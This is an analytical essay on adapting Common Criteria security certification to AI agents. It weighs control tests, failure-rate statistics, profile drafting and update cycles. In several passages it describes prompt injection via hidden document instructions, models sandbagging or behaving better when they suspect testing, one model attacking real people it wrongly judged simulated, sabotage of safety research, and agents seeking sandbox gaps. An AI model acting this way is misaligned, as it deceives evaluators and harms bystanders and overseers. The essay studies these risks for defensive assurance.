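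The second and third conditions are much harder to meet with agents. Suppose a tester gives the money-laundering agent a document with a hidden instruction to close the case, and the agent leaves the case open. It may have recognised the instruction as illegitimate, but it would also appear to pass if it had skipped that page, hit a software error, or misread the instruction. A firewall's designers can make the device log the reason for each refusal. An agent can write an explanation too, but that explanation also comes from the model under test and may not describe what caused the refusal. Testers would probably get better evidence by varying the document and seeing when the agent's behaviour changes, though this takes many more runs.

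Evaluators also test less thoroughly where testing is hard. Patel's example is a device that can both receive encrypted connections and start them. Receiving is easy to test because the evaluator starts the connection from their own computer, which has all their tools. When the device starts the connection, the evaluator depends on whatever commands it offers, and Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device and run them there. The certificate records a pass for both roles and does not show which was tested less thoroughly. This is one evaluator's experience, and Patel does not estimate how common the problem is.

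The prescribed tests are weakest on combinations of functions. Patel calls them "a list, not a matrix", since evaluators try each function alone and nothing requires them to check how two functions interact. With agents, interactions can matter a great deal. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

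The people running an agent scheme will probably be tempted in the same direction. Summaries of routine alerts are easy to test in bulk. It is much harder to test a handover to a tired analyst, a tool that fails halfway through a task, or an action that nobody can undo. Hsu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a coverage record that lists the conditions, actions and safeguards tested and flags the gaps. This record gives readers more information than a Common Criteria certificate does. But the draft sets no minimum for coverage or the number of runs, so a Profile with a large disclosed gap could still be valid.

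### Agents that suspect a test

A firewall handles a packet the same way in a laboratory as in an office, unless someone has programmed it not to. But capable AI models often consider whether they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

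A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two forms of this. A model may hide a dangerous ability by underperforming, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Either would undermine the 3/n calculation, even with more runs of the same kind, because the runs would measure how often the agent fails when it suspects a test.

There is less evidence that considering the possibility of a test changes what a model does. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reported neither the direction nor the size of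 the effect. An assessor therefore cannot use the 43% figure to decide how many clean results to discount.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

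An agent profile should therefore count a test failure in full but give less weight to a clean record from a model that suspected it was being tested. Assessors can also measure whether models recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. They separately tested whether the models could tell evaluation from real use.

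Realistic tests should help as well. A bank that tests in its own environment could mix test alerts into the agent's normal queue. A model would probably find these harder to recognise as tests than the shared benchmark that Hsu and colleagues propose.

### Controls can be tested without the agent

The best reply to all this is that a bank can limit what the agent is able to do, so it need not rely on the agent's judgment for everything. Permissions, spending caps and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach) are ordinary software with settings that someone can write down and check.

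A tester can check limits on an agent's actions without running the agent. To check that the money-laundering agent cannot alter customer records, a tester can take its credential and try to change each type of record. To check a $1,000 cap on an agent that makes payments, the tester can request $1,000, then $1,000.01, then several smaller payments that together exceed the daily limit. The model plays no part in these tests, so the results do not depend on its variability or on whether it suspects a test. Hsu and colleagues apply this standard to shared platforms, where forbidden actions should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy" and one counterexample disproves the claim that they are unavailable.

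Richard and colleagues describe checkers that inspect an agent's decisions as it makes them. The checkers sit between the model and its tools and block any action that breaks a precise rule, such as a requirement for prior authorisation. Testers can try each rule in turn, but the method works only where someone can state the rule precisely. That is easy for "no payment above $1,000" and very hard for "no unreasonable recommendation".

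Controls also limit the damage an agent can do, even if nobody knows its failure rate. An agent restricted to $1,000 per payment and fifty payments a day can lose at most $50,000 a day, provided the restrictions hold and it has no other way to reach the money.

But controls fail too, often in familiar ways. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Trying to reach an outside address before each evaluation would probably have exposed the mistake. Testers should also treat a capable agent as one of the attackers the sandbox has to resist, because it may look for gaps.

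Controls also cannot ensure that the agent does its permitted work well. An agent that screens for money laundering can be perfectly restricted to read-only access and still recommend clearing a criminal. An agent profile should therefore state claims about the controls separately from claims about the quality of the agent's work, even when both concern the same action.

| Claim about the money-laundering agent | Kind | Suitable test | Form of the result |
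|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot close a case | Control | Send the request directly with its credential | Pass or fail |
| It does not try to close a case | Judgment | Many runs, including hostile documents | Bound on a rate, plus a record of attacks tried |
| It cannot reach outside addresses | Control | Attempt connections from inside the sandbox | Pass or fail |
| It stops when an alert is outside its domain | Judgment | Many varied alerts just beyond the boundary | Bound on a rate |
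| It invents no facts | Judgment | Compare many narratives with the source records | Bound on a rate |

Analyst approval belongs partly to each group. A tester can check directly that the software requires someone to press the approval button, but needs a sample to find out whether the analyst catches bad recommendations.

Most Common Criteria practice applies directly to an agent's controls. A profile can list the requirements, prescribe a test for each, specify the exact configuration and require exact conformance. The known weaknesses of this practice also apply, so the profile should require tests of controls in combination and tests on the live configuration instead of a special build.

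When a requirement concerns an agent's judgment, testing can't show that the agent will never do what it "must not" do. The profile would instead need to set a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and a minimum number of independent runs, and specify who chooses the cases. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1% of out-of-domain alerts, testers would need about 300 runs on such alerts without a miss. Resistance to attack needs a separate entry that states how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and what they tried.

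## Who writes the profiles, and what makes one weak?

An evaluation can show only that a product meets its stated requirements. If those leave out the attacks a buyer faces, more thorough testing does not help that buyer. Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, gives a deliberately contrived example. A customer needs software that always paints the screen black. Shapiro writes a program that very reliably paints it red, and the program earns an accurate EAL4 certificate despite being useless to the customer.

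### How a threat drops out of a claim

Profile writers first describe a security problem, made up of threats, the organisation's own policies, and assumptions about where and how people will use the product. They then write objectives that answer the problem. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that the writers divide these objectives between the product and its environment. Only the product's objectives become functional requirements, and the laboratory has nothing to test for the rest.

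One of their sample threats is that an attacker may intercept the product's communications. The authors of a profile could deal with it in three ways:

- They could require the product to encrypt its traffic. The laboratory then tests the encryption.
- They could make the customer responsible for providing a protected network. Nobody tests the network.
- They could assume that nobody will ever connect the product to an insecure network. The threat then disappears from the document.

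All three choices can lead to a certificate. A vendor can also remove a threat from the evaluation by drawing the evaluation boundary to exclude the part of the product it affects, as with the firewall company whose most advertised feature was outside its evaluation.

Patel blames organisational pressures for most badly drawn boundaries. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, while some consultants look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. Certifiers sometimes object. According to the revision history of one published security target, the vendor expanded the boundary to answer a certifier's comments. Another target's history shows that the vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. Patel does not estimate how often reviewers catch a claim that is too narrow.

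### The Windows 2000 evaluation

Microsoft (2002) announced on 29 October that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate after a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The company said the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far.

The requirements came from NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which rewrote the C2 class of the December 1985 Orange Book in the vocabulary of the Common Criteria. NSA intended the profile for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. It lists no threats because NSA derived its objectives from policies, such as limiting information to people who need to know it. NSA nevertheless described conforming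 products as suitable for commercial and government use.

The assumptions excluded most of what an attacker might do. Under them, administrators were not careless, negligent or hostile, and users cooperated "in a benign environment". Any other system the computer communicated with had to be under the same management and follow the same security rules, which ruled out connecting to the internet.

Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, said this meant users should not connect the computer to the internet or run e-mail, and should install software only from developers they trusted completely. Shapiro thought Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to document that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

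Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) goes beyond the profile by adding nine threats, including a hostile system that imitates the login screen to steal passwords, and by covering encrypted files and encrypted network connections. But it takes most of its assumptions from NSA, and it assumes that the customer protects the network cables and equipment. It also excludes e-mail services, web-based applications, certificate authority services and firewall functions from the evaluation, although many customers would have wanted a server for these purposes.

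The American scheme's reviewers described the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment" in NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). They added that users might try to bypass the security controls, which is hard to reconcile with the profile's assumption that users are cooperative.

The same report records two disputes over what the profile required. NSA had listed two ways of selecting security events for an administrator to review: record everything and search it later, or filter events before recording them. Windows 2000 offered only the first. NIAP decided that NSA had meant either one, but that the Common Criteria format gave it no way to write "either/or". The second dispute concerned a requirement to test the underlying machine on which the security functions depend. Microsoft and its laboratory argued that the hardware was inside the target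 of evaluation, so there was no separate underlying machine. NIAP agreed after "considerable discussion". Both rulings favoured the vendor for reasons that seem plausible, but a buyer who read only the profile would have expected two features that the security target did not claim.

In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) accepted that the profile was too weak for a computer connected to the internet, but asked who had claimed otherwise. Jarvis thought buyers should read the security target and compare it with their own needs. This is sound advice, but Microsoft's talk of real-world scenarios did not encourage buyers to follow it.

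The EAL4 evaluation method requires evaluators to examine a sample of the code, and to continue sampling if the first sample raises concerns. Jarvis also corrected Shapiro on this point, since Shapiro had written that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Microsoft exaggerated the scrutiny when it credited the laboratory with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

Shapiro called the profile the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, thought it might be the best Microsoft could do, and considered commercial Unix-based systems no better. Jarvis disputed that it was the most complete, pointing to a stricter profile for systems that enforce access rules users cannot override, but agreed that Windows could not have met the stricter one. Shapiro had an interest in the matter, since Shapiro's group was building EROS, a research operating system that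 the critique promotes at the end. But the main criticism rests on NSA's own text rather than on Shapiro's word.

In Microsoft's announcement, John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner recommended that certification at such levels be "a top criterion for all software purchases". The same day, he told Reuters that this type of evaluation "isn't testing for flaws", according to an extract that Gutmann (2002) posted in *Windows 2000 declared secure*. The two remarks are compatible, but a customer who read only the announcement would not have seen the second.

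*Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), a post to the same mailing list, says officials accepted such a low bar partly because the evaluation community wanted products to be able to pass, so that vendors would get used to evaluations before it raised the stakes. Shapiro was an active participant in these arguments and asked readers to be sceptical. If that was the strategy, the community was slow to raise the stakes. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) responded to Microsoft's certificates for Windows XP and Server 2003 by reminding readers of the same profile's assumptions. The profile stayed on the international list until March 2013, according to Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles*, although the date does not show how many products still relied on it.

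### Moving the drafting to technical communities

According to Jarvis, profiles had been slow to catch on because writing one was optional, took a lot of work from people independent of the vendors, and was useful only if customers or their representatives defined their own security needs. Shapiro thought most customers lacked the expertise to do that well. In January 2000 the American government began requiring evaluations for products that handle national security information. Vendors needed certificates, and they used the profiles that existed.

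The United States later organised the drafting through technical communities, standing groups that write a profile and keep it up to date. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) invites government agencies and industry to join them, and directs people who want to work with testing laboratories and foreign agencies to an international users' forum. International communities write "collaborative" profiles, which later became important for mutual recognition. ND-iTC, which wrote the firewall module, is one of these international communities.

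Three other reforms came with this change.

**Exact conformance** makes products comparable by ruling out additions as well as omissions. Two certified firewalls that claim the same profile and make the same permitted choices have met the same requirements. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, also checks for exact conformance when a vendor wants its product on the American list. But exact conformance does not strengthen a weak profile. If the rule had applied in 2002, Microsoft would have had to drop its nine extra threats and keep NSA's assumptions.

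Prescribed tests, like the mandatory ones for firewalls, let a second laboratory repeat the first one's work and let a vendor test its own product before paying for an evaluation. ND-iTC publishes its tests so that developers, evaluators and users share an understanding of which aspects of a product the laboratory tests, "and to what depth".

**Technical decisions** are published rulings that correct or clarify a profile between versions. They resemble the two rulings on Windows 2000, but later versions of the profile incorporate them. The revision history in NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) shows how much correction a profile can need. NIAP issued version 1.0 on 20 October 2014 and added encryption options in version 1.1 sixteen days later. A 2016 version added clarifications in response to inquiries, and the 2019, 2021 and 2025 versions incorporated technical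 decisions.

Profiles also began to change much faster. Three early versions of the mobile device profile lasted from about six months to just over two years before the Common Criteria archived them. The Windows 2000 profile had lasted more than thirteen years.

### What the reforms cost

Drafting by committee can pull requirements down to what most vendors' products already do. A vendor whose product would fail a proposed requirement has a reason to oppose it, and the community needs vendors' knowledge. Exact conformance then prevents a vendor with stronger protection from getting credit for it. This argument is based on incentives, and measuring the effect would require comparing drafts with final profiles.

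New kinds of product also have to wait to be evaluated. *Common Criteria Evaluations for Cloud-Based SaaS Products*, a page by the certification consultancy Corsec, describes a policy that NIAP had to introduce before laboratories could evaluate cloud software. The policy had to address remote testing and what counts as the evaluated configuration, because a laboratory cannot bring a cloud service in for testing as it would a physical product.

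Some products fit no profile. Patel gives the example of evaluating a program that depends on the computer where the customer installs it against a profile for self-contained appliances. The vendor cannot fix this mismatch by rewriting its security target.

Powell (2013), then deputy manager of a testing laboratory, wrote in *The Gift of Guidelines* that NIAP's new profiles seemed to come from "isolated silos". Powell could not see why attacks on a device's source of randomness were in scope while undocumented interfaces were not. The profiles set plenty of objectives for products but none for the evaluation itself, so profile authors and evaluators had to guess what it should establish. Powell wanted a common policy that profile authors would make specific. For example, if the policy required a check for "publicly known" vulnerabilities, each profile would name the databases to search. NIAP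 has since moved some common functions, such as encrypted connections, into shared packages, which should reduce the inconsistency.

Sun and colleagues took part in an Australian project, the Development of Australian Cyber Criteria Assessment, which wrote a protection profile for appliances that manage encryption keys. The partners they name are Australia's certification authority, the security company QuintessenceLabs and academic researchers. A research centre partly funded by the government supported the work. That is a lot of organisation for a profile that covers one kind of appliance. They name no user group as a partner, although they say a user or group of users usually writes protection profiles. The people who know enough to write requirements tend to be those who make, certify or study the products.

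### Narrow scoping survives exact conformance

Exact conformance controls what a vendor must include after choosing a profile, but the vendor still chooses the profile. If a product works both as a network device and as a virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote users an encrypted connection to an internal network, the vendor could have it evaluated for only one of those uses. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), an advisory from the DoD Office of Inspector General, gives this example. It followed an audit of two products from the software company Ivanti, a VPN and a product that controlled access to networks, both of which NIAP certified in February 2024. The Inspector General found that NIAP had not required laboratories to test the core features of products, including these two, and that its public list did not clearly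 show which features they had tested. An agency could therefore buy a listed product and unknowingly rely on a feature that no laboratory had tested.

In February 2025 NIAP revised Policy Letter 12, its rules for accepting products, to require that the profile cover a product's core functionality. It defined this as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", according to *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* by the testing laboratory atsec. The laboratory reads the rule broadly and expects NIAP to ask, for instance, why a vendor whose product connects to wireless networks has not claimed the module for wireless clients.

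NIAP had already required exact conformance for years, so the new rule is good evidence that exact conformance had not stopped vendors from making narrow claims. It is too early to judge whether the new rule will stop them. The rule depends on marketing, which vendors control, and on whether a suitable profile exists. The firewall company that mainly advertises application filtering would still have a problem, because the firewall module has no requirements for that feature.

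### Who will write the agent profiles?

The first agent profiles will probably come from the companies that build and run agents, working through industry consortia. MLCommons already has banks in its financial services group, and NIST's initiative supports industry-led standards. Customers of those banks are less likely to take part, as are specialists in attacking agents, unless somebody pays them. Drafting also takes expertise that most of the people who need protection lack, so the conditions that produced weak Common Criteria profiles are mostly present.

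The incentives are somewhat better in two cases. A bank that runs an agent bears some of the losses when the agent fails, whereas Microsoft did not run its customers' servers. The company behind AIUC-1 also offers insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to write requirements that prevent claims.

Agent schemes should also have less trouble with boundaries around actions. Under the draft by Hsu and colleagues, a bank's claim fails if the agent's permissions extend beyond the listed classes of action, and software can check that. Gaps are more likely to come from assumptions. For each assumption in NSA's profile, there is an equivalent that a profile writer might be tempted to make about the money-laundering agent.

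| Assumption in the 1999 profile | Likely equivalent for an agent | What would go untested |
|---|---|---|
| Users cooperate in a benign environment | Customers' documents contain only information | Hidden instructions |
| Other systems follow the same rules under the same management | Other agents follow the bank's rules | Errors and attacks passed between agents |
| Administrators are careful and follow the guidance | Staff who edit the agent's instructions and settings do so correctly | A careless change that widens what the agent does |
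| The customer protects all connections | Tools return accurate data | False or altered records |

A profile will probably mention hostile inputs, since the draft already includes them among its test scenarios. The more likely weakness is that it will require agents to resist them without specifying the attacker's skill, the time available or which inputs count as hostile.

Interactions between agents are easier to leave out altogether, because a Profile covers one deployment. If a data supplier's agent starts writing the summaries that the bank's agent reads, both could pass their own assessments without anyone testing them together. The draft's catalogue includes controls for communication between agents, but the bank decides which to use.

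Profiles will cover rare actions poorly because authors and testers draw their cases from ordinary work. An agent that handles thousands of routine payments may reverse a large wire transfer twice a year. Its logs will contain almost no examples of a reversal, so somebody has to invent the 300 cases needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A consortium under pressure to publish would be tempted to leave the action for a later version of the profile.

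### What an agent scheme could adopt now

Exact conformance has to wait for a shared profile with minimum requirements, but prescribed tests and published corrections can start before then. MLCommons could publish a test for a single requirement along with the Profile Validator, then issue a public correction whenever someone finds that an agent can pass the test without meeting the requirement. People are still discovering how agents fail, so these corrections would probably be frequent, as they were for mobile devices.

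An agent scheme could also improve on the core functionality rule. A laboratory that evaluates a firewall does not see how customers will use it, so NIAP has to rely on marketing. A bank has logs of what its agent does, so the scheme could require the claim to cover every class of action and every source of input in the last ninety days of logs. The claim should also cover everything the agent's permissions allow, because the logs may miss rare actions.

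The wording of individual requirements matters just as much. Consider this one, which would look reasonable in a first draft:

> The agent shall be resistant to manipulation by untrusted content.

It does not define "resistant" or "untrusted", and two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. A testable version for the money-laundering agent might read as follows, with numbers that a technical community would need to settle:

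1. **Inputs.** Untrusted content means any text that someone outside the bank can write or influence, including payment references, uploaded documents and the output of other companies' agents. The bank may not assume that any of it is harmless.
2. **Controls.** The assessor uses the agent's own credential to try to close a case, contact a customer and change a record. Every attempt must fail.
3. **Known attacks.** The assessor selects 300 alerts from different customers, all of which the agent correctly escalates when nobody has tampered with them. The assessor adds an instruction to recommend closure to each alert, using methods drawn at random from a published list. The agent must still recommend escalation, and cite the suspicious transactions, in all 300 cases.
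4. **New attacks.** Two specialists who did not build the agent spend ten working days trying to make it recommend closure. They may read its instructions. The report lists their experience, what they tried and every success. After any success, the bank must repair the agent and the assessor must repeat the third and fourth steps.

The third step requires a correct recommendation so that a crash or a skipped page does not count as resistance. A clean result would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1% for attacks like those on the list. The fourth step gives no such figure, but it shows how hard somebody looked. It also takes the most work, at twenty days of skilled labor for one requirement, so a committee of vendors would be most likely to cut it.

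## What do cost, delay and product updates do to a certificate?

A Common Criteria evaluation has usually cost a vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars and taken from a few months to two years. The delay also hurts buyers, because the vendor keeps changing the product while the laboratory examines one version. By the time the certificate arrives, the vendor may be selling a newer version that it does not cover.

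### What vendors paid

*Information Assurance* (2006) is an audit of NIAP by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. GAO obtained cost and time ranges from laboratories for evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 and plotted them on scales ending at $350,000 and 25 months.

Other estimates are less official. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated set of lecture slides, gives separate ranges for EAL2 and EAL4. FCW's *GAO* (2006) quotes a Cisco manager who thought six months would be ideal. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) repeats a figure from earlier studies. DLT's *Uncommon Criteria* (2011) is a technology reseller's blog post.

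| Source | Evaluation | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin | EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| UT Austin | EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |
| FCW | Cisco's experience | Not given | 10–18 months |
| Jackson | Typical | $250,000 | 2 years |
| DLT | Depends on level | Can exceed $250,000 | 1–2 years |

Newer figures are less precise. In *sec-certs*, a large automated study of Common Criteria certificates, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time at months or even years. Patel (2026) gave much the same range but cited *sec-certs* for it, so it is not a new measurement. In the United States, the ranges by level are now mainly of historical interest because NIAP no longer uses the levels.

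The durations are also hard to compare. According to GAO, vendors count from when they decide to seek a certificate until they receive it, while laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to complete their documents before testing could begin. If the four to six months for EAL2 covers only the laboratory's work, adding the paperwork gives ten to twelve months, near the lower end of Cisco's range.

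The laboratory's fee is only part of the cost, because the vendor also has to prepare the evidence. Jackson reports that aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 can double a product's development time. A vendor that has kept its documents up to date pays less for its next evaluation.

Rework is the hardest cost to predict. Patel estimates that checking a product against every requirement in its profile takes one engineer about a week. A vendor that skips this check may have to pay for repeat tests, a new firmware release and another review of its security target, which would delay the sale that depended on the certificate.

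### Why evaluations run late

A false claim in the security target, such as one that lists an encryption option the firewall lacks, often goes unnoticed until testing. By then the company has signed its contracts, settled the boundary and passed the document review, so Patel considers this the most expensive time to discover it. If the profile requires the missing feature, everyone may have to wait for new firmware.

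Evidence also goes out of date during an evaluation. Each packet capture applies to one build, so a vendor that changes the build halfway through can make weeks of captures useless. Documents written for another purpose also cause delays. A specification assembled from sales datasheets may explain what a firewall is for but not how its interfaces behave, and the laboratory will keep returning it until it describes that behavior.

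Some delays depend on other companies. A device's encryption keys need a source of randomness, which is often in a chip the vendor licensed from a supplier. Evaluators need to know how the source works, but the supplier may refuse to explain. Evaluators also need a large sample of its raw output, sometimes more than the device can store. Patel describes scripts that move the data off the device in pieces. A bank would have a similar problem if an assessor asked how a model provider had changed its model.

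The government's reviewers, whom NIAP calls validators, were another bottleneck. NIAP lost about ten in fiscal year 2005, four government employees and six contractors. GAO reported that many of the rest were close to retirement, that recent graduates did not find the job attractive, and that a new validator needed 12 to 24 months of training. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

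GAO's numbers allow a check on the waiting time. In a steady queue, the average stay is the number of products in the queue divided by the number that enter each month. There were 142 products in the queue and five to seven entered each month, so the average stay was about 142 / 6, or 24 months. This is approximate because the queue was growing and some vendors may have stalled, but it agrees with Jackson's two years.

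NIAP responded by redesigning its reviews and preparing to charge vendors for them. The Department of Defense told GAO in 2007 that budget constraints had led NIAP to concentrate on this work. GAO had also recommended that NIAP consider collecting data on the flaws that evaluations found and vendors fixed, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented. The lack of resources therefore also limited the evidence on whether the evaluations were worth their cost.

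Buyers noticed the delays in evaluation. Of the 18 federal agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten said the products on NIAP's list were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, called the length of evaluations "a huge problem". Symantec's head of product certification wanted evaluations to start earlier, using a more general security target, but Dale did not want NIAP to evaluate products still in development.

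### Patching a certified product

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the certified firewall and the company releases a patch. Customers can either install the patch and no longer be running the certified version, or keep the certified version with its publicly known flaw. Patel thinks this can happen without anyone being negligent, because the problem comes from certifying a fixed version of a product that changes.

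Installing the patch is usually safer than keeping the certified version, so a rule that requires the certified version can make a network less secure. This choice comes up often. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team found that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smart cards became public after certification.

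The Common Criteria process for updates is called assurance continuity. The vendor lists its changes and explains their effect on security in an impact analysis report. If the scheme accepts the changes as minor, it issues a maintenance update, which extends the certificate to the new version without another full evaluation. Major changes need a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse work from the earlier evaluation.

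Janovsky and colleagues looked at how well this works when a product has a known vulnerability. They searched for products with at least one vulnerability that became public after certification and before a maintenance update, then read the updates by hand. They found 25 updates, all of which contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, and three things troubled them:

- One update dealt with a vulnerable feature by revising the guidance so that the feature, which was off by default, stayed off. The flaw apparently remained in the product.
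- Another update fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several updates argued that the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation. The reasons were in impact analysis reports that the public cannot see.

Janovsky and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 handled vulnerabilities badly, so the study does not give a failure rate. Leaving a feature off can also be a reasonable fix, and some of the vulnerabilities may have been outside the boundary. But a buyer cannot check either possibility without the report. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the reports and listing every vulnerability the vendor considered.

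Under the European Union's certification scheme, EUCC (Regulation 2024/482), a vendor can have its patching process evaluated together with the product. It can then use that process for patches that affect only functions outside the target of evaluation, for minor changes specified beforehand, and for confirmed vulnerabilities with critical effects. In the last case, the vendor may distribute the patch while the laboratory re-evaluates it. A major change that fixes a less serious flaw still has to go through the ordinary process.

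An agent's owner will face the same choice. Suppose hidden instructions in customers' documents can fool the money-laundering agent's current model, and the provider releases a version that resists them. The bank can switch and void its Profile, or keep the Profile and an agent that criminals know how to fool. It may not have this choice for long, because a provider that hosts the model can retire the old version.

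### How much of an agent's life would a certificate cover?

Suppose an evaluation starts when a version is released and takes T months, and the version stays in use for L months. The certificate can cover at most this share of the version's life:

max(0, 1 − T/L)

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. For a bank that switched to each model on its release date, L is five months.

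| Length of evaluation | Largest share of the version's life covered |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 90% |
| Two months | 60% |
| Four months | 20% |
| Six months | None |

Even the four to six months that laboratories took at EAL2 would therefore leave the bank with little or no time covered by a certificate. By contrast, if a firewall vendor supports a version for three years and the evaluation takes one, the certificate can cover the remaining two years.

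A bank could keep the old model longer so that the certificate covers a larger share of the model's time in use. If the bank ran Fable 5 for a year and the evaluation took six months, the certificate would cover half of that year, provided Anthropic kept the model available. But the bank would go without any improvements in Fable 5.2 for seven months. It could also start testing before a model's release if the provider gave it early access. GAO described a vendor that entered evaluation before releasing its product to the public.

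The real share could be much smaller, because an agent's tools and instructions change as well as its model. Suppose a bank changes the model every five months, a tool once a month and the instructions twice a month. If the changes come at different times, the deployment changes 0.2 + 1 + 2 = 3.2 times a month, or about once every ten days. If every change voided the certificate, a two-week evaluation would usually be out of date before it finished. How a scheme decides which changes void a certificate is therefore at least as important as how fast its assessors work.

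### Would expiry dates and automatic tests help?

Hsu and colleagues deal with ageing by limiting how long a Profile lasts. Both of their worked examples, the money-laundering agent and an agent that writes code, have a validity window of at most one month. This keeps old results from circulating for years, but it means repeating the work at least once a month.

Monthly Profiles at Level 3 could require more assessors than exist. A team that spends two weeks on each assessment can do 26 a year, enough to keep about two agents on monthly Profiles. A bank with 100 agents at Level 3 would need around fifty teams. Unless assessments become much quicker, banks will probably seek Level 3 for only a few agents or press for longer validity periods. The draft also suggests revoking Profiles after a fixed number of days unless the owner reasserts or retests them. Reassertion would take little effort,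 but it would only show that the owner still believed the claim.

The draft also gives each Profile a machine-readable invalidation list, which names the changes that void the Profile or call for partial retesting. Changes that ordinarily void a Profile include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, and any change to the model or surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour. In one of the draft's examples, a vendor updates the model behind a payments agent, the bank suspends the Profile, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. This improves on the Common Criteria, under which a firewall's configuration can depart from the certified one without anyone noticing.

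However, the list depends on somebody deciding whether a change can alter behaviour, and the bank has a reason to decide that it cannot, just as firewall vendors have a reason to call a change minor. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full evaluation. Whatever the rule, the bank should have to publish its reasons for treating a change as minor, because undisclosed reasoning was a large part of the problem with the 25 maintenance updates.

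A Profile could also expire in parts. Testers can check the money-laundering agent's permissions without running its model, so those results can stand when the model changes. Only the results about the agent's judgment need to lapse. Until the bank replaces them, analysts could investigate each alert from the beginning and treat the agent's recommendation as a second opinion. The bank could then install an urgent model update immediately, much as EUCC allows for critical patches.

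Automated retesting would shorten T, but it would speed up only some of the work. The sample requirement for resisting hidden instructions includes 300 runs on known attacks. If each run takes ten minutes, a hundred copies of the agent can finish them in half an hour. A person who spends five minutes checking each result needs 25 hours. The two specialists looking for new attacks need ten working days, so the whole evaluation takes about two weeks however quickly the runs finish.

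Cheap tests also make it easy to try again after a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without an error. If its owner repeats the test every month for a year and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a clean record rises to about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). A scheme therefore needs a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones. It also needs fresh test cases, because developers who see the same ones each month can tune the agent to pass them.

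For software that changes weekly or daily, Patel suggests certifying the process that produces it and spot-checking the results. This seems less promising for an agent's judgment, since a well-run process can still produce a model that behaves unexpectedly. Patel also suggests certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest change.

### Certifying the platform once

The Platform Baseline Profile applies much the same idea to agents. An independent assessor checks the bank's shared platform at Level 3. Each agent on the platform can then have a Level 1 Profile, which software generates largely from the platform's own records. If the platform assessment cost $250,000, a typical Common Criteria figure, and 500 agents used the platform, that would be $500 per agent.

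A platform assessment does bring a saving, but it covers only containment. If nobody had tested the money-laundering agent's recommendations, its headline level would still be Level 1.

Agents that share a platform also share its faults. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a template that grants too much access, which would affect every agent built from it. A breach of the platform's limits voids the Profile of every agent that relies on them. Smart cards are a precedent in the Common Criteria, since many products reuse the same certified chips and software. After researchers found a flaw in one cryptographic library, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to it and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

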